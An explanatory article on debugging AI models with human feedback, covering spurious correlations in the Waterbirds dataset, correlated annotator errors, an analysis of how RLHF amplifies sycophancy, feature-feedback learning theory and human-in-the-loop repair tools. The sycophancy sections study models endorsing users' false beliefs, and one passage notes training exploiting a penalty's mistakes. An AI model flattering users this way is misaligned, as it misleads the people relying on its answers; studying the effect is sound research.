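# Human feedback in model debugging and its effect on AI robustness

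## What it means to debug a model with human feedback

Model debugging means finding a systematic failure in a trained AI model, working out its cause and correcting it. Much of that work depends on human feedback, which is any human judgement that developers use to change a model or to accept or reject its output. A person may relabel a photograph, describe in a sentence an error the model keeps making, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Developers want to make the model more robust, so that it keeps performing well when inputs differ from its training data or when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. But feedback can also pass people's mistakes on to the model.

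### A bird classifier that reads the background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of pictures that many later researchers have used to study this kind of failure. Each picture shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a new background of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a model can get nearly all the training pictures right from the background alone.

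The link between background and bird is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Such patterns often come from the way people select data, according to *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024). Ordinary training makes the problem worse because it minimises the average error over all examples. If the background is easier to learn than the shape of a bird, the model will come to depend on the background.

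Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these pictures. It scored 97.3% on average on test pictures, but it looks less successful when the result is split into four groups.

| Group | Training pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 79% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 60% |
| Average, weighted by training pictures | 4,795 | 97.3% |

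The accuracies by group come from slides that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) prepared for a conference talk on the same work. The picture counts come from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups automatically. The 60% in the fourth row is the model's worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst. It barely lowers the average because the average weights each group by its share of the training pictures, and waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of them. If all four groups counted equally, the average would be about 83%.

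That difference matters as soon as the mix of pictures changes. Such a change is called a distribution shift, which means that the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Suppose a nature reserve used this classifier on pictures from cameras in a meadow where geese graze. Most of the waterbirds in the pictures would be on land, and accuracy on them could fall towards 60% even though the model had not changed.

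Similar faults occur where the stakes are higher. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the model could predict the diagnosis from the markers without using any information from the lungs.

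### The debugging loop

Debugging has four steps: noticing a failure, finding its cause, changing the data or the model, and testing again on fresh cases. Developers often repeat these steps. People can contribute at every step, and their contributions can go wrong in different ways at each one.

Noticing the failure is harder than the table suggests. Sagawa and colleagues knew which four groups to compare because they had planted the fault themselves. Developers working with real data rarely have group labels, and labelling every example by hand is often infeasible, as Delzer and Bender note. They also tried an automated tool that clusters pictures by the features a model relied on, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or the rare groups very small. Training results don't reveal the failure either, because the bird classifier was right on practically every training picture,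 including the 56 waterbirds on land.

Some failures do not show up as wrong answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent (a model that can call tools such as web search) on a mixture of factual and mathematical questions. Every factual question carried a meaningless tag made to look like a web index entry. When the researchers put the tag on school-level maths problems, the agent ran a web search on 40.1% of them, against 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was about the same either way (83.0% and 84.4%), so a person who checked only the final answers would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

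The four-group table suggests that the background explains the pattern in the errors, but a direct test is better evidence. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports one on a different Waterbirds model and 1,000 test pictures. The researchers blanked out the regions that the model had kept as foreground and left the rest of each picture. The model still correctly classified 90.6% of landbirds on land and 97.3% of waterbirds on water. Its accuracy was only 30.3% on landbirds over water and 34.5% on waterbirds over land, well below the 50% expected from chance, as one would expect if it relied on the background. Removing the background instead raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%. The foreground regions came from the model itself, so they may not match each bird's outline exactly, but the pattern is hard to explain without the background.

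A person usually supplies the hypothesis for a test like this, but language models can now do some of that work. In *UNMASK* (2026), a system for text classifiers, a language model reads batches of training texts and proposes possible shortcuts. Each proposal comes with a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so the researchers can check the proposal against the data.

The third step is repair. Developers can correct labels, add or remove examples, give some examples more weight, or change what training optimises. Sagawa and colleagues changed what training optimises. Each of their 4,795 training pictures had a group label, and they trained the model to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% for a carefully tuned ordinary model to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. The method worked well only when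 they also stopped the model from fitting the training pictures perfectly. The group labels came with this artificial dataset, but somebody would have to produce them for a real one.

Retesting needs cases that played no part in the diagnosis or the retraining and that can reveal whether the model still uses its shortcut. A random slice held back from the original data has the same 95-to-5 split between backgrounds, so a model that has kept its shortcut will still do well on it. Delzer and Bender give this as a reason why standard tests overestimate how well models generalise. Sagawa and colleagues avoided the problem by spreading each type of bird evenly over both backgrounds in their test pictures, which they could do only because they were making the pictures. Anyone using ordinary photographs has to find some of waterbirds on land. Under the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US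 standards agency, developers should measure accuracy on test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, but breaking down the results by segment of the data is optional.

### What people contribute

Human judgements reach a model in several forms, and the form limits how much a person can tell it.

| Form of feedback | Example | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Waterbird", or "land background" | Noticing the failure, changing the data |
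| Correction of an explanation | A heat map shows that the model relied on the waves, and a person marks them as irrelevant | Finding the cause, changing the model |
| Description in words | "It goes wrong when there are trees" | Finding the cause, changing the model |
| Hard example | A photograph of a gull in a car park | Changing the data, testing again |
| Preference | A choice between two written answers about the bird | Changing the model |
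| Approval or rejection | An ecologist accepts or overrules an identification | Before an output takes effect |

Labels are the most familiar form of human feedback. An annotator is a person who labels, compares or corrects examples used to train or test a model. Annotators' random slips partly cancel out over many examples, but annotator bias does not, because it is a systematic tendency in people's judgements away from what the model should learn. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of the wildlife pictures in ImageNet, a very widely used collection of labelled photographs, had the wrong label. The class "kit fox" contained a systematic error. The kit fox is a single species, but people also call any young fox a kit, so 92% of the pictures in the class showed the young of other foxes. Hiring more annotators who share that misunderstanding would not help. A model trained on these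 labels learns the wrong animal, and its mistakes count as correct on a test set with the same labels.

A corrected explanation gives the developer more information than a label does. In most of the work on text classifiers surveyed in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), people saw which words a model had relied on and marked the ones it should ignore.

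A description in words can cover thousands of pictures. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) built a web tool that shows a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions side by side and asks the user to complete a sentence: "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." Software then divides the training pictures of that class into those that match the phrase and those that do not, and retrains the model's final layer to do well on both sets. The method needs a good phrase and a second piece of software that can recognise in a picture what the phrase describes, but it needs no new pictures or labels for individual backgrounds.

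Preferences matter most for chatbots, where a question may have many acceptable answers and no single correct label. Annotators see two answers and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score well on the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot therefore learns from human judgement indirectly, through a reward model that can have faults of its own. If annotators happened to choose longer answers more often, the reward model could learn to score length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) attempts to correct faults of this type. A related problem is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's view even when it is wrong. This can arise when annotators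 favour answers that agree with them.

Another model can also replace the annotator. To repair their agent, Yang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and penalised the calls it rejected. Needless searches on the maths problems fell to almost zero. People still had to define "necessary" and write the judge's instructions.

### Repair and review

The last row of the table, human review, differs from the others. A person checks a model's output before it takes effect, but the model itself does not change. For example, an ecologist who overrules a wrong identification corrects that record, but the classifier can still make the same mistake on the next picture. In repair, developers use human judgements to change the model.

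Suppose the bird classifier labels 100 pictures of waterbirds on land with 60% accuracy, so 40 labels are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of those errors but mistakenly changes 3 of the 60 correct labels. The records are now 87% correct, but the classifier is still only 60% accurate, and so are any new records that nobody reviews. Repairing the classifier itself would affect every later picture, with or without a reviewer, so a bad repair could do as much harm as a successful one does good.

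People often use "human in the loop" for both retraining a model on human feedback and having reviewers check its outputs, and evidence for one then gets used to support the other. A study in which retraining raises worst-group accuracy doesn't show whether a tired reviewer will spot errors late in a shift, and a high rate of caught errors doesn't show that the model has improved. The two practices overlap when developers save reviewers' decisions and train on them later. Errors that the reviewers missed then enter the training data marked as correct.

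### What the evidence has to settle

People who give feedback may not find the model's real fault. The 26 non-experts who used Lee and colleagues' tool all saw the same kind of evidence, but on the bird task their phrases ranged from "forest" and "no water" to "beak", "wings" and "length of leg". Some of these phrases name the background and others describe birds in general, and the software will retrain a model on any of them.

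A convincing test of the correction has to use new data that includes conditions nobody had in mind when they made it. A model that no longer depends on water and forest may now depend on some other shortcut, such as the colour of the light, and the four-group table would not show this.

Whether human review makes it reasonable to rely on a system depends on how many errors reviewers catch, how many correct outputs they wrongly change, and whether they trust the system more in cases where it is more reliable. An ecologist who has watched an image classifier label 97 of 100 pictures correctly has good reason to stop looking closely, and will then be less likely to notice when it mislabels a goose.

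## Theory of when feedback repairs a model and when it passes on bias

A common way to reduce the effect of annotators' mistakes is to ask several people the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three annotators each mislabel 20% of pictures, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly two of them err on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of pictures, and all three err on 0.2³ = 0.8%. The majority label is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half a single annotator's error rate. With five annotators the figure is 5.8%, and with eleven it is 1.2%.

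*Jury Theorems* states that if voters err independently and each is right more often than not, the accuracy of the majority rises with the size of the group and tends to 100%. It calls the independence assumption "highly problematic", even for voters who never talk to each other. Annotators who work separately can still make the same errors, because they look at the same blurred photograph, read the same instructions and may have learned the same wrong definition.

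If the 20% error comes from a shared misunderstanding, all three annotators mislabel the same pictures, and the majority is wrong 20% of the time however many more people vote. The mislabelled kit foxes in ImageNet are an error of this kind. Most real groups lie between full independence and complete overlap. *Odds Law* (2026) estimates that n voters whose votes have correlation γ are about as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are about as informative as ten independent ones. Correlation alone only slows the improvement from adding voters, but more voters can't correct the cases where most of them would be wrong. If 60% of annotators would mislabel a certain kind of picture, adding annotators makes a wrong majority more likely.

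Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the problem of shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three language models made trading calls on the same shares. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% expected if their errors were independent. Neither result measures how much human annotators' errors overlap.

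### From comparisons to a reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a shared bias affects a chatbot trained with RLHF. In the cases they study, a user's message conveys a false belief, which the chatbot can either endorse or correct.

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. It gives every answer a score, and it assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′,

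P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

where r is the score, or reward. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. Solving for the scores gives the difference in reward as ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer y. If annotators prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correction 55% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

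### How training enlarges a small gap

Before RLHF, the base model already gives various answers to any prompt. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that it gives answer y, and π(y | x) the probability after training. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over the trained model's answers. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model. It is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed. A larger β weakens the penalty for moving away, so training pushes harder towards high rewards. Many other papers put β in front of the divergence, which reverses the effect of a larger β.

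The best possible π has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the formula by solving it for r and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the base model gives the agreeable wrong answer 20% of the time and the correction 80%, so the odds of the wrong answer are 0.25. With a 55% preference for the wrong answer, training multiplies those odds by (0.55/0.45) to the power β. At β = 10 the multiplier is about 7.4, which raises the odds to 1.86, so the model gives the wrong answer 65% of the time.

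| How often annotators prefer the agreeable wrong answer | Rate at β = 1 | Rate at β = 5 | Rate at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 17% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

The same procedure nearly removes the fault in the 45% row and makes it the usual behaviour in the 55% row. How strong a setting such as β = 10 is depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Researchers do use strong settings. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment equivalent to β = 50 in this notation, although its reward model may have had a different scale.

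Random error has a milder effect. If half of all choices in the 45% row were coin flips, the observed preference would move to 47.5%, the reward gap would halve, and at β = 10 the rate would fall to 8% instead of 3%. The noise would weaken the repair without reversing it, and a larger β would make up the difference. A small sample of comparisons can also mislead by chance, but this risk shrinks as the sample grows. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that, if the data cover the relevant features and the reward is linear in them, the trained model's shortfall is at most of order 1/√n for n comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. But if annotators have a 55% preference for agreement, collecting more of their comparisons only makes the estimate of the 0.20 gap more precise.

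### The general condition

Real chatbots have far more than two possible answers. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. The main theorem of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in the rate of endorsement:

change = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

After training, the rate of endorsement is the base model's average of A × exp(βr) divided by Z, where Z is the base model's average of exp(βr). Subtracting the original average of A leaves the covariance over the base model's answers, divided by Z. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when endorsing answers have a higher average of exp(βr) than correcting ones.

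Because A is either 0 or 1, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base model's rate of endorsement. The change is therefore small when the base model almost never endorses the false belief. If the base rate in the worked example were 1% instead of 20%, the same 55% preference would raise endorsement to only about 7% at β = 10.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the condition for sycophancy to rise becomes that endorsing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. This mean-gap condition can fail at larger β, because the exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few outstanding corrections outweigh many mediocre ones once β is large enough, so sycophancy first rises and then falls as β grows.

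A reward model can also change a chatbot's answers without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, the base model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The corresponding theorem is

change = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking matters here, so a slight preference can do as much harm as a strong one. In the two-answer example, the agreeable answer wins whenever it appears at least once among the N drafts. The chance of that is 67% for five drafts and 89% for ten, whether annotators prefer it 51% or 95% of the time. With a real reward model the scores of endorsing and correcting answers overlap, which makes the effect less abrupt.

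### What kind of annotator bias matters

To relate the reward to annotators' preferences, Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic for each prompt. They average ln(P / (1 − P)) over all pairs of one endorsing and one correcting answer, where P is the probability that annotators prefer the endorsing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model accurately describes the annotators' preferences and there are enough comparisons, this statistic equals the mean reward gap. A positive value then means that weak optimisation will increase sycophancy.

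The statistic concerns agreement with the user's view, whatever it is, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of a dispute can still be strongly biased. Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Annotators may like answers that seem supportive, or they may share the user's misconception and prefer the answer that matches their own view. In the second case, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and do not test it.

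The share of votes that endorsing answers win does not determine the sign of the statistic. Suppose 90% of endorsing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are about −0.09, so very weak optimisation makes the model slightly less sycophantic. At β = 1, however, the rate of endorsing answers rises from 20% to about 25%, because training has mostly removed the terrible answers and favoured the endorsements that annotators liked.

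The Bradley-Terry model may also misdescribe people's preferences. It requires the log-odds of preferring a to c to equal the log-odds of preferring a to b plus those of preferring b to c. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers that breaks this rule, in which the bias statistic is +0.316 but the fitted reward gap is −0.066. They also prove that a positive bias still produces a positive gap if it is large compared with the reward model's average error in predicting preferences. For the 0.20 bias in the worked example, with all preferences between 20% and 80%, that error would have to be below about 3 percentage points. The guarantee is therefore of little use for mild biases, which can still do harm.

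### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions from general-knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and added a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a follow-up that challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

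The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The share favouring agreement was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers next divided the prompts by whether the reward model had scored agreeing answers higher, and ran best-of-N sampling with a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The theory predicts this, but the test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The result mainly shows that a tilt in the reward measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

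The 30–40% figure needs some caution. The supportive and accurate answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in length or confidence as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for this. Agreeing with the user is also not an error for some of their prompts. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the chatbot's favourite colour.

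None of these tests measured the annotators, so the claim that biased people produce a biased reward rests on the theorems. Direct evidence that annotators are biased is mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only a modest preference for agreeable answers in three datasets, often largest where agreement was appropriate. OpenAI's withdrawal of an over-agreeable GPT-4o update in 2025 is consistent with the theory but doesn't isolate the cause. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes that models give too much weight to any claim they are given. In its experiments, models deferred to every type of source tested, and more strongly to sources described as accurate. That could explain why a base model endorses false beliefs 20% of the time, and biased comparisons could explain a later rise.

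### Penalising agreement

If the trouble is a reward gap, developers could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues looked for the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result, in KL divergence, that endorses false beliefs no more often than the base model does. The answer is to train on r − λA for prompts that contain a false belief, with

λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are the base model's averages of exp(βr) over endorsing and correcting answers. In the worked example λ is 0.20, exactly the original gap, and the rate returns to 20% at any β. The penalty prevents amplification but leaves the base model's own sycophancy in place. It also requires software that recognises when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees, and training may exploit that software's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty.

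Features of a model's answers tend to occur together, so penalising one during training can push the model towards another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small Llama model, its answers became shorter as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real repair from a shifted bias, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Developers therefore have to examine the answers that the newly trained model gives. None of the 30 published repair methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to establish that it worked.

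### A teacher who gives a reason

A preference doesn't tell the learner why one answer is better. In 2018 Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues studied a richer kind of feedback in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*. Their example is a program learning to classify animals:

1. A new animal arrives, say a seahorse.
2. The program predicts "mammal" and gives an earlier animal as its reason: a seahorse is like a horse.
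3. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label, "fish", and names a feature that separates the two animals: it lives in water.

The theory assumes that the teacher divides the world into m groups, that every animal in a group has the same label, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. For example, living in water can separate the group that contains seahorses from the group that contains horses, even though it doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too.

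The program keeps a list of rules, each based on a remembered animal. When the horse rule wrongly covers a seahorse, the program adds the condition "does not live in water" to that rule. When no rule applies and the default label is wrong, it starts a new rule.

With a perfect teacher, the program makes at most m² mistakes in total, where m is the number of groups. Every mistake adds one condition to one rule. There are never more than m rules, because each one covers the whole of a different group, and no rule has more than m conditions, because each condition after the first excludes an entire group. With ten groups the limit is 100 mistakes, however many animals arrive and however many features they have.

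This is a strong form of robustness because the limit holds for any order of inputs. If the program receives only land animals for a year and then only sea creatures, the distribution shift cannot push the total above 100, as long as the ten groups cover the new animals and the teacher keeps correcting errors.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an example of how much reasons can help a learner. Every case has infinitely many yes-or-no features, one of which determines the label. If the teacher gives reasons, the learner makes only one mistake, because the first correction names that feature. With labels alone, the learner can be made to keep making mistakes forever, because infinitely many features always remain consistent with what it has seen.

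The evidence outside the proofs is slight. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method on a table of 101 animals with 21 features. In the run they report, it made 14 mistakes before settling on a final set of rules. Software acted as the teacher and picked a separating feature at random. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the work, objected that the method seems to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user. The program must also be able to check the named feature in every new case, which is easy in a table with a column for "lives in water" but much harder in a photograph.

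### When the teacher is wrong

People will not always follow the protocol. A teacher correcting a bird classifier might say that a goose differs from a pheasant because the sky behind it is grey. This may be true of the two photographs, but it does not distinguish geese from pheasants in general. The original program would permanently add the condition to its pheasant rule and then fail to recognise pheasants under grey skies.

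In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) count both unusual animals, such as the platypus, and human mistakes as exceptions. The original theory could treat each exception as a new group, but the number of groups might then grow with the number of features, which has no limit. Their program instead changes a rule only after people have named the same feature in several corrections, and it deletes rules that receive too many conflicting corrections.

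Their limit on mistakes depends on how alike the exceptions are. With ten groups and five exceptions, the limit is 375 mistakes if no two exceptions give the same wrong feature against the same rule, and 915 if all five can. Similarly, random annotator errors are easier to filter out than errors that annotators share.

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) presents a simpler program with a better limit of m(m − 1) + mk mistakes for k exceptions. The program acts on every correction immediately but deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, since only an exception can make a rule that long. In the same case, the limit is 140 mistakes, whether or not the exceptions are alike. If animals arrive at random and a fixed share of them are exceptions, another of Sabato's programs has an error rate that approaches that share. A teacher who breaks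 the protocol on 5% of cases can therefore leave the learner with errors on about 5% of cases, however long the teaching lasts.

These results depend on the neat division into groups. For teachers in general, Bar Oz and colleagues prove a limit of (k + 1)d + k mistakes, where k is the number of exceptions and d is the best achievable limit with a perfect teacher. They also show that no program can do much better in every case. Each exception may cause about d further mistakes, because it can make a whole sequence of later explanations useless. Bad explanations can therefore do more harm than wrong labels. With d = 10 and 100 exceptions, the limit with explanations is 1,110 mistakes, while for learning from labels alone it is 100 plus a constant multiple of about 42. This comparison holds d fixed, but good explanations often make d much smaller.

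In all of these limits, a mistake means a disagreement with the teacher. A teacher who believes that every young fox is a kit fox can follow the protocol perfectly, giving the same label every time and naming a feature that separates young foxes from adults. None of this feedback counts as an exception under the theory, and after very few corrections the program learns to identify young foxes instead of kit foxes.

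## Experiments in which people diagnose a model's faults

The mathematics of teaching with reasons assumes that the teacher can name the feature that matters. A person debugging a real model has to infer the fault from wrong answers, heat maps or lists of features, and software then has to turn that diagnosis into a change in the model. Few experiments test both steps. Many measure the repair of a fault that the researchers planted or already knew about, while others measure whether people find the fault.

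### Marking what a model should ignore

In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez let a person mark the parts of an input that should not affect the answer, such as the water around a bird. They add a term for these marks to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

prediction error + λ × Σ [A_nd × ∂(Σ_k log p_nk)/∂x_nd]²

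Here x_nd is the value of feature d (such as a pixel) in example n, and p_nk is the probability the model gives class k for that example. A_nd is 1 if the person marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's predictions would change if the feature changed slightly. The outer sum runs over all examples and features, and λ sets how much the marks count.

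A small bird classifier might have two inputs, webbed feet (f) and water (w), and log-odds of af + bw for "waterbird". With two classes, the derivative with respect to w is (1 − 2p)b, where p is the probability of "waterbird". If b is 3 and the model is 95% sure, the squared term is (−0.9 × 3)² = 7.29. If b falls to 1 and a rises enough to keep the model equally sure, the term falls to 0.81. Training therefore shifts the model from water to feet. If every waterbird in the training pictures is on water, both versions fit the labels equally well, so only the person's mark moves training towards the better one.

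Most of the work on text classifiers that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed relies on similar marks. However careful people are, they can only mark something that occupies a place in the input. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, note that heat maps can miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour, and can't highlight something that is absent. One of their datasets has 1,507 pictures of follicles from rat ovaries. The correct way to tell a growing follicle from an earlier one is to count layers of cells, but growing follicles are usually also bigger, and size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the pictures. If a model judged by size, its heat map could still highlight the follicle, and a biologist would then see nothing to mark as wrong.

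### Describing a failure in words

A phrase can describe faults that have no fixed place in a picture. Clarify, the tool in which Lee and colleagues had users describe a classifier's errors, matches phrases to pictures with a program called CLIP. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions, and it converts a phrase such as "forest" and each picture into lists of numbers, e_T and e_I. The similarity between them is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

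sim(I, T) = (e_I · e_T) / (‖e_I‖ ‖e_T‖)

Pictures above a threshold count as matching the phrase. The tool shows the user how the phrase divides the pictures and scores, from 0 to 1, how well the phrase separates errors from correct predictions. A low score can mean that the user's idea is wrong or that CLIP does not recognise what the phrase describes. The user can then try other wordings.

Retraining then minimises the larger of two average losses, one for the matching training pictures and one for the rest of the class. If the model does badly on waterbirds in forests and well on other waterbirds, the forest pictures determine the loss until the gap closes. This method resembles the one Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, but uses one phrase instead of thousands of group labels.

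The 26 non-experts spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the model's task was to recognise blond hair. Few of the blond people in it are men, so models tend to misclassify blond men.

| Training | Birds: worst group | Birds: average | Faces: worst group | Faces: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
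| Ordinary, with classes balanced | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Users' phrases, mean of 26 users | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Best user's phrase | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Full group labels (Sagawa's method) | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The best user's phrase worked about as well as full group labels. For the mean user, the gain depends heavily on which training method is the baseline. Lee and colleagues report an average increase in worst-group accuracy of 17.1% in both their preprint and the version published in 2024. In their table, the gains over ordinary training are 6.4 points on birds and 52.6 on faces, and the gains over balanced training are 21.2 and 17.9. On birds, the mean user's phrase also lowered average accuracy by 11.9 points, which is a poor trade unless unusual backgrounds will be much more common in use than they were in training.

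The analysis probably makes the users look better than they were. Users could enter several phrases, and the results use each user's phrase with the highest worst-group accuracy. Picking that phrase requires group labels, which the tool is supposed to make unnecessary. The phrase with the highest tool score was not always the same one. On the faces, "men" had the highest tool score for eight users, but it gave the best worst-group accuracy for only two (four if we count phrases such as "short haired men").

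Some of the successful phrases also have little to do with the known fault. The best phrases for the faces included "pink", "smiles" and "white backgrounds", yet worst-group accuracy varied little between users, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Balancing the classes had already raised worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8% without any feedback. Much of the gain on faces may therefore come from how the software retrains the model, whatever the phrase. The main comparison doesn't include retraining on random phrases, which would show how much the users' observations added.

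Lee and colleagues also used the tool themselves on ImageNet, where nobody had planted a fault. They found 31 groups of pictures on which a standard model did badly. For example, it recognised sliding doors in buildings but got every sliding door on a car wrong. Retraining without new pictures raised average accuracy on the 31 groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. They used ImageNet's validation pictures both to find the groups and to test the retrained model, so part of the gain may be chance. A group picked because one model failed on it will often look better with any new model.

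An automatic tool for finding biases did worse on several of the same classes. It often proposed words that merely described the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. Retraining on its suggestions lowered accuracy on the difficult groups from 45.2% to 44.3%. But Lee and colleagues were experts on their own tool. Some non-experts wrote phrases as general as "the model is wrong", and some noticed only large, obvious objects.

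### Testing and repairing in rounds

The ImageNet study made one pass from diagnosis to repair. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) present AdaTest, a method for language software that repeats the cycle many times. Its testing loop has four steps:

1. A person writes a few test sentences on a topic, such as neutral statements about identity. The model may pass all of them.
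2. A language model (GPT-3 in these experiments) writes hundreds of similar sentences, and the software ranks them by how close the tested model comes to failing.
3. The person looks at the top few and keeps the real failures. A model that labels "I am tired of being silenced" as negative is correct, so that sentence goes.
4. The kept sentences go into the next request to the language model, which then writes harder ones.

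According to Microsoft, where Ribeiro and Lundberg worked, one failure found with this loop was a commercial model classifying "I am a racial minority" as a negative statement. In the user studies, people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with the loop as with CheckList, an established method in which people design the tests themselves. People without programming experience looked for harmless political statements that a moderation system would misclassify as toxic, and they found up to ten times as many with the loop as with an improved version of an existing crowdsourcing tool. Raters who held the political views being tested judged these participants' tests to be twice as good when the participants shared those views as when they held opposing ones. A group of testers with similar politics would therefore probably miss more failures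 involving opposing political views.

Finding more failures is useful only if the repair works, and a first repair often creates a new fault. Microsoft's account describes a sentiment model that wrongly labelled statements about immigration as negative. After the researchers trained it on the failed tests, it passed them all, but a second round of testing showed that it now labelled almost every statement about immigration neutral, including hostile ones. The old tests could not have revealed this problem because the model had been trained on them. Training on the new failures as well removed the second fault without bringing back the first.

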